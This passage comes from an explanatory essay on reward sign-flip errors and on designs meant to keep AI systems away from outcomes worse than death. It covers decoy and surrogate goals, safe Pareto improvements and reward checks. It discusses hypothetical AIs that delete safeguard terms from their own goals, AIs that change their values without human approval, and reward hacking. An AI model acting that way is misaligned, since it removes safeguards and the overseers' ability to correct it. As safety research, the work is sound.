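Even then, that person needs to understand what they are seeing and be able to act on it. The people labelling GPT-2's output would easily have recognised that something was wrong, but they could not stop the run and the developers were asleep. Anirandis expects developers to watch a more important AI round the clock. Computing time is expensive, so companies have a reason to train overnight, and continuous supervision would then need several shifts of people with the authority to stop the training.

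Careful developers and good tools do not guarantee that someone will catch the error. One participant in the discussion replied to Anirandis that many organisations have sanity checks, automated tests and careful staff, and that each of these sometimes fails. They would all have to fail together only once for a disaster to happen. Training can also be so fast on a large enough cluster of computers that a developer might make a faulty change and miss the whole reversal while away for a few minutes.

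These cases are a biased sample, since an incident that a developer stops within minutes is less likely to make the news. They may also exaggerate how hard a sign flip would be to spot, because agents that hack during a hacking test appear to be doing their job, while a chatbot that insults every user does not. Still, the cases are strong evidence that developers don't always notice misbehaviour at once, even when it is serious.

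How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the AI could do permanent harm. A nine-day delay would be tolerable if the AI took a year to do such harm, but could be fatal if it took a week. GPT-2 could not have done permanent harm however long the error went unnoticed. The fourth condition therefore becomes easier to meet as AIs become more capable, even if their developers get no worse at noticing problems.

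### Acting on tiny probabilities

Suppose a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginably large number of people unless you pay $5. You don't believe it, but you can't give the claim a probability of exactly zero. If you decide by multiplying the harm by its probability, the stranger can always make the threat large enough that you ought to pay. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people take it as a sign that something is wrong with the calculation.

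The optimist on LessWrong raised this objection to worrying about sign flips. If forced to give the stranger's claim a probability, the optimist would say about one in a million, because hardly anyone could make a million such statements and be wrong only once. But they still wouldn't pay, so they thought it a mistake to act on a one-in-a-million probability chosen only out of discomfort with anything smaller.

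The worried commenter replied that their estimate had a more concrete basis because the bug had already happened once. That is evidence for only one of the four conditions. Aviation safety and asteroid defence also deal with probabilities of around one in a million, and few people call that Pascal's mugging. But engineers can test aircraft parts and astronomers can track asteroids, while nobody has comparable data on how often a flipped AI would have an accurate goal and escape control.

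Another reply is that nobody is exploiting the reasoner here. Paying the stranger seems foolish partly because it would encourage more threats. Guarding against a bug doesn't reward anyone for making threats, so the participant who made this point thought "finite Pascal's wager" would be a better name for the problem. The optimist wasn't persuaded. They would also reject the original wager, which is an argument for religion based on infinite rewards in heaven and infinite punishments in hell, even when someone offers it sincerely and isn't exploiting anyone. I think the reply removes one reason for ignoring small probabilities but doesn't show that we should act on them.

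The objection has less force when the precaution is cheap. Take the invented values from the first section, with flourishing at +100 and torment at −10,000, and suppose a precaution halves the probability p that the AI brings about torment instead of flourishing. Its expected benefit is

½ × p × 10,100 = 5,050p.

If the precaution means giving up a millionth of the value of flourishing, or 0.0001, it is worth taking whenever p is above about 1 in 50 million. Someone who believes p is 1 in 30,000 and someone who believes it is one in a million should both take it, even if they never settle their disagreement. If it means giving up a hundredth of that value, or 1, p must be above about 1 in 5,000. The worried commenter would then have accepted the precaution at their original estimate of 1 in 3,000 and rejected it at their revised one.

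Torment might be far worse than −10,000, and then even a precaution that takes a lot of resources could look worthwhile at any probability people are likely to suggest. The calculation then starts to resemble the mugging again, because the answer depends almost entirely on the size of the harm. A precaution that takes few resources can be justified without such extreme numbers.

The worried commenter suggested that an extra hour spent reading the code could have prevented the GPT-2 bug. The optimist replied that somebody would also have to persuade other developers to take the problem seriously, and that the main effect might be to make them think people who worry about AI risk are crazy. The optimist expected this harm to outweigh the benefit even if the risk were 1 in 30,000. The worried commenter conceded that shouting at researchers wouldn't work and thought ordinary alignment research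 was probably more important, but still considered sign flips vastly easier to deal with than alignment as a whole. Developers have a reason to check for sign errors even if they believe none of these estimates, because a reversed training run wastes a lot of expensive computing time.

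## What would keep an AI away from these outcomes?

Yudkowsky's general answer is hyperexistential separation, the principle that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than death. Developers would still try to prevent errors, but they would also choose a design in which any remaining errors would lead to something less terrible.

### A small target

On Arbital, Yudkowsky thinks developers can keep an AI's design far from any that would create a hell, but not equally far from those that would cause ordinary extinction. An AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits, so every useful design is close to one that would cause extinction. Developers can only try to prevent the errors that lead there. But an AI would create a hell only if something in it singled out very bad outcomes. Few designs do that,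 so developers can avoid them all and still build something useful.

An AI is less likely to cause torment if its design is several errors away from doing so, because several errors rarely happen together. If one error with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening would be enough to cause torment, requiring three such errors would lower the chance to 1 in a billion, provided the errors are independent. They often aren't, since one confused programmer could make all three, so the real benefit would be smaller. Yudkowsky wants the extra distance because developers' reasoning about how to prevent errors may itself contain errors, and those are likely to lead to nearby designs.

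### A decoy for a flipped AI

One way to move an AI further from these outcomes is to give it a goal that would make it pursue something harmless if the sign were flipped. Yudkowsky considers the goal U = V + W, where W makes a meaningless event the worst thing that can happen. In his example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular long number on it. Nobody would write that number by accident, so W has no effect on what the AI normally does.

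The table uses the invented values from the first section. W subtracts 20,000 points if such paper fills the whole universe, and proportionally less if it fills only part.

| Outcome | V | W | V + W | −(V + W) | −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +100 | 0 | +100 | −100 | −100 |
| Extinction or paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal torment | −10,000 | 0 | −10,000 | +10,000 | +10,000 |
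| A universe of numbered paper | 0 | −20,000 | −20,000 | +20,000 | −20,000 |
| **What the agent picks** | | | flourishing | paper | torment |

If an AI's goal ranks a universe full of paper as the worst outcome, the AI still picks flourishing when the signs are correct. If the sign of the whole goal flips, it fills the universe with paper. Everyone dies, but this is no worse than a universe of paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to make paper, since the AI most wants to avoid it.

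The penalty has to grow with the amount of paper. If the first sheet took off all 20,000 points and further sheets took off nothing, a flipped AI would score almost 30,000 by printing one sheet and using the rest of the universe for torment. With a proportional penalty, it gets twice as many points from using any part of the universe for paper as for torment, so it uses everything for paper.

### Why the AI would remove the decoy

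Yudkowsky rejects this proposal because an AI that can revise its own goal would delete W. Suppose the AI is about to build a successor and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the successor's goal will flip. It judges its options by its current goal, V + W.

| Successor's goal | Score without a flip | Score with a flip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| V + W | +100 | −20,000 (paper) | 79.9 |
| V alone | +100 | −10,000 (torment) | 89.9 |
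| V plus a new decoy | +100 | 0 (some other harmless object) | **99.9** |

The AI scores deleting W higher than keeping it, even though deleting it brings back the risk of torment. Changing the numbers wouldn't solve this, because a flipped AI prefers paper to torment only if W makes paper score lower than torment. With that scoring, an unflipped AI would rather risk torment than risk paper.

The third row comes from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which points out that the AI might use the same method again and adopt a new decoy. The new decoy would protect people just as well, but the AI would then have the same reason to replace it. Baumann thinks the problem can be overcome, and suggests making the AI value keeping its current goal. He admits that it isn't clear how to do this, and that making goal changes impossible could rule out some that are worth making for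 other reasons.

Yudkowsky's own fix is to choose an event that nobody cares about but that would happen at least once unless prevented. The AI then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without W would let the event happen. Suppose W also takes off 1 point if the event happens at all, and the AI can easily prevent it. By the AI's measure, keeping W gains 1 point if the goal doesn't flip but loses 10,000 if it does. The AI therefore prefers keeping W to deleting it only if it thinks the chance of a flip is below about 1 in 10,000.

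Taking off 50 points instead would raise that threshold to about 1 in 200. But the AI would then be willing to give up half the value of flourishing to prevent an event of no importance. Yudkowsky therefore says W must have a low enough weight that the AI spends only a little effort on it.

### When only part of the goal flips

Neither version of W helps if only V flips. The score is then −V + W (last column of the first table), so the AI still avoids paper, but torment gets the highest score.

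This could easily happen if V came from a reward model and a programmer added W in the code, because reversed labels would then flip V but not W. The GPT-2 bug also seems to have had the net effect of reversing one term of the reward but not the other. Developers could instead train the reward model to give numbered paper its lowest score, so that a sign error in the model's output would flip both parts. But the decoy still wouldn't protect against an error that affected only what the model had learned about suffering.

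Baumann also describes a different solution by Stuart Armstrong. Robert Miles had asked whether any goal leads to good outcomes when maximised without leading to bad ones when minimised. Armstrong suggested choosing two excellent outcomes, scoring one +1 and the other −1, and scoring everything else 0. An AI with this goal would aim for the first outcome, or for the second if the goal's sign were flipped.

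A more general version rescales V to run from 0 for torment to 1 for the best outcome, then multiplies it by a harmless switch that the AI can set to +1 or −1. If the sign of the whole goal flips, the AI sets the switch to −1 and still makes V as high as it can. The same happens if only V's sign flips. The switch doesn't help if reversed labels give torment a score of 1. It also creates a new danger, because if it ever got stuck at −1, an AI with the correct goal would prefer torment, which scores 0, to flourishing, which would score −1.

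### Leaving the worst outcomes out of the goal

Yudkowsky's deeper solution is to leave V out of the AI. He has in mind an early AI that is limited to particular jobs for its operators and otherwise changes the world as little as possible. The operators approve certain effects, and the AI avoids all others, good or bad, so it doesn't need a description of the worst effects to avoid them.

Suppose such an AI gets 100 points for building a bridge and loses 1 point for each effect that the operators haven't approved. If the sign flips, it doesn't build the bridge and causes as many other effects as it can, which could easily kill everyone. But its goal doesn't distinguish suffering from any other effect, so it has no reason to cause suffering in particular. A small error in the AI's design could therefore still lead to extinction, but it would take a much larger one to lead to torment.

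Such an AI could still learn from human judgments. Yudkowsky suggests that the people labelling examples could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. They could give less serious harms another label, which tells the AI to describe those harms to its operators. This would give V a minimum value in the training data. OpenAI's rule against explicit text had the opposite effect.

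Two outcomes with the same label can still get different scores. A network might estimate a 99% chance that extinction is "bad" and a 99.9% chance that torment is, because torment looks even less like the acceptable examples. An AI with a flipped goal that sought the highest estimate would then choose torment. Yudkowsky warns that some errors might lead back to the true V in ways like this. One remedy would be to treat all estimates above, say, 95% as equal, so that the AI would have no reason to prefer torment to extinction.

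An Arbital commenter doubts that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values freedom from pain, you have to compare it with being in pain. These comparisons don't have to include extreme pain, but the AI may extrapolate from milder cases. If it learns from headaches that each unit of pain subtracts 1 point, a flipped version will aim for as much pain as possible. Designers would therefore have to cap the penalty as well as keep extreme examples out of the training data.

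Another objection, mentioned in the first section, is that an AI with a floor at death can't choose death over something worse. To weigh this against the floor's benefit, let p be the small chance that the goal flips, and c the small chance that the AI has to choose between extinction and torment. Without a floor, a flip leads to torment, but the AI makes the forced choice correctly. With a floor, a flip leads to extinction, but the AI might choose torment in half of the forced choices. The floor makes torment less likely if p is greater than c/2. For an AI that builds bridges, c is probably tiny, and its operators could make the choice themselves. For an AI that governs the world, c could be much larger.

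Gloor suggests giving experimental AIs "dummy goals", which are easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly becomes very powerful. He also proposes a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. For this to help with a sign flip, the criteria must not depend on the faulty sign. Gloor expects it will be hard both to find criteria that people with different values accept and to make sure the backup takes over at the right time.

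### Surrogate goals

Yudkowsky also meant his decoy to deflect threats, and other researchers have developed this part of the idea much further. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann with coining the term in 2017. Yudkowsky considered a similar idea independently.

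In Baumann's example, Bob can demand money from Alice by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. She hopes that Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still give him the money, but if she refuses and he makes the sphere, she loses nothing she originally cared about.

Several conditions have to hold for this to work:

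- The surrogate goal should rarely matter when nobody is making threats, or Alice will waste effort on it. Platinum spheres of that size hardly ever occur naturally.
- Bob must not be able to threaten both goals at once. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both.
- Bob has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. This is difficult because, once she does, she has a reason to keep it secret.
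- Threatening the sphere should be about as attractive to Bob as threatening her life. If it is much easier, Alice will face more threats. If it is harder, Bob may go back to threatening her life.

These conditions can conflict. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people learn what others care about largely by watching what they do. If Alice never spends anything on preventing spheres, Bob has little reason to believe she cares about them. If she does spend something, her surrogate goal interferes with her other goals. Building AIs whose goals others can inspect might avoid this conflict.

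Private information causes another problem. Alice may think Bob would find it easier to make a sphere than to kill her, not knowing that he has an easy way to kill her. She can allow for this by making the sphere a more attractive target, but that weakens her bargaining position. Threats can also affect other agents. Alice's relatives want her to live, so a threat to kill her pressures the whole family. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob may prefer the original threat because it affects all of them at once.

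Baumann offers surrogate goals as a possible answer to Miles's question about goals that are safe to minimise. But a surrogate goal that works against threats doesn't necessarily work against a sign flip. If the surrogate goal has the same weight as the original goal, a flipped AI is indifferent between making spheres and causing torment. Baumann also describes a version in which Alice objects to spheres only if someone makes them to carry out a threat. A flipped AI with that goal would gain nothing from spheres made for any other reason, so torment could still be its best option.

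### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. In one of their examples, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent has a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money, so Alice could instead threaten to burn $100, which would cost her the same but wouldn't harm Bob. The agent should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

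The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They tried four methods:

1. They explained surrogate goals to the model in a prompt and asked it to adopt one.
2. They fine-tuned the model to respond to money-burning threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
3. They asked the model to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation, with a separate prompt for each step.
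4. They used the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The prompts are separate, so the model sees only the ordinary threat in the third step. This matters because a model that knows the threat won't really harm anyone might be less willing to give in.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method both matched the original responses much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threats, it changed the models' responses by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 was an exception because it refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

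The agents could only give in or refuse. A real business might respond to hostile advertising with its own advertising, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also tested only how the threatened agent responds, not whether a real extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. The players agree in advance to write down their moves as tokens and accept new payoffs. In the table, the first number in each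 pair is the first player's payoff.

| Moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which moves make sense, so the players should choose the same moves as before. No player is worse off under any combination of moves, and most payoffs improve.

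If both players write "dare", their new payoff comes from a lottery in which they actually dare with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each. The other new payoffs use an extra move called "concede", which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never normally choose it, but both players gain if the first pays some of the 8 to the second. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger than under earlier methods.

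The agents still have to agree to use a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes agents that bargain through computer programs. Each program works out the default outcome, then switches to a better one only if all the programs propose the same one. Otherwise, each program acts as it would have by default.

Another risk is that an agent will make tougher demands because a failed negotiation is no longer as bad. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, expects other agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage tougher demands. Exactly how they would check this is still an open question.

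### AIs that do not model people

A task-limited AI's goal leaves out the worst outcomes. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* explores a more drastic option, which is to keep the AI from knowing about people as well. If such an AI's goal flipped, it would not know what people dread. It would also be worse at manipulating people and a less useful target for threats based on human values.

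Some existing research doesn't require human models, including work on agents that people can safely interrupt, ways to measure side effects, and ways to keep an AI confined. Kumar and Garrabrant also suggest that some methods that rely on human feedback might work with feedback from an independent algorithm instead.

They accept that such an AI may be hard to put to good use. Even if it could prove difficult theorems or build things atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use these abilities to improve the future, and specify each useful task precisely without mentioning human preferences. Written specifications tend to leave out things people care about. An AI that models people can fill some of these gaps by working out what its users meant.

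It may also be impossible to keep out all information about people. A transport system is for people, so describing a good one reveals something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain clues about whoever designed them. And if modelling people is the best way to do many valuable jobs, developers who avoid it may lose out to competitors who don't.

### Checks on the code and the reward

Ordinary engineering checks don't require a new kind of AI. Tomasik suggests one such check, which is to have separate teams write their own versions of the goal. This would work well against sign errors, because if one version were flipped, the two would conflict on almost everything. But both versions could be wrong in the same way if the teams used the same reversed labels.

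Developers could also check that the reward scores known bad outputs lower than known good ones. Suppose the correct reward ranks 90% of such pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent. If a test uses 20 pairs and requires more than half to be ranked correctly, the correct reward will fail about once in 140,000 tests, and an exactly reversed reward will pass about once in 1.4 million. The test works with ordinary bad outputs, so developers don't have to describe the worst possible outcome.

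The test has to use the final number that the training program maximises, since a sign error could be introduced after the reward model calculates its score. The test also needs pairs from every subject, because a reversal that affects only medical answers could pass a general test. Developers should repeat the test whenever they change the code. They could also train a small model for a few steps and check whether the good outputs become more likely.

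A person watching the outputs can catch errors that these tests miss, which is why OpenAI suggested letting any labeler stop a run. An automatic monitor could do the same at any hour, provided its judgments didn't come from the reversed reward model.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An AI could also treat its reward as evidence of what its designers want instead of as the final word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In the formula, w is the true reward and s is the one they write down:

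P(s | w) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour that s produces in training).

β measures how good the designers are at choosing rewards. The AI uses this formula to work backwards from s to the rewards that the designers might have meant.

The researchers tested this in simulated maps where a robot had to reach a target. The training maps had dirt and grass but no lava. Any reward value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the designers' reward contained no reliable information about lava. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava. A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it.

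Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to crossing lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across the lava saves 2 points. The shortcut is worth +2 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. The researchers instead had the robot plan for the worst case, in which the shortcut is worth −8, so it goes around. The same caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

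Inverse reward design could help with a sign error in a part of the reward that made no difference during training. If the designers accidentally gave lava +10 instead of −10, the robot would treat that number as untested by the training maps. But the method wouldn't fix a complete reversal. The robot assumes that the stated reward leads to good behaviour in training, so if that reward is −V, it would conclude that its designers want −V.

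Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption that the stated reward is nearly right. Their method trains an AI on the stated reward, then asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference AI. It uses their answers to learn a correction g, so the repaired reward is

repaired reward = stated reward + g.

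It then trains the AI on the repaired reward and repeats the process. At first, the method favours corrections that lower the score of bad behaviour and, where possible, leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. In tests designed to encourage AIs to exploit flawed rewards, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

This advantage depends on the stated reward being mostly right. If its sign is flipped, so that it is −V instead of V, the correction has to be 2V, which is as hard to learn as V. People would still quickly notice that something was wrong, because they would prefer the reference AI in almost every comparison. But the first AI has to act before anyone can compare its behaviour, so the test is safe only if that AI can't do serious harm during it. Reversed preference labels would also push the correction in the wrong direction.

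### Models that already know what people dread

Yudkowsky's deeper solution requires an AI that lacks the information to work out which outcomes are worse than death. Language models trained on human text already have much of this information. Developers could remove descriptions of torture from the training data, but medical, legal and historical texts also contain a lot of information about suffering. A model could infer more from what people try to avoid. Removing all of this information would make the model much less useful.

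Developers can still apply the principle to a model's goal, even if they can't apply it to the model's knowledge, by not training the model on a detailed ranking of terrible outcomes. For example, they could give all seriously harmful answers the same low score and use a separate filter to decide which ones need an urgent response. A reversed reward would then favour harmful answers without favouring the worst ones over the rest. However, the reward would no longer teach the model that some harmful answers are much worse than others.

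Keeping the worst outcomes out of the reward removes one direct route to them, but other routes remain. OpenAI's o3-mini became more malicious even though it was rewarded only for inaccuracy, so a model can behave worse than its reward calls for.

After the GPT-2 bug, OpenAI publicly suggested letting labelers stop a training run. This safeguard would limit how long a flipped AI can train, but it isn't hyperexistential separation, because the AI's design would remain just as close to its opposite.

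For threats between AIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to ask AI companies to avoid accidentally ruling out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed everyone, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. The AI would then have to judge correctly that the change is a surrogate goal and that no humans can be consulted, at a time when nobody could correct it.
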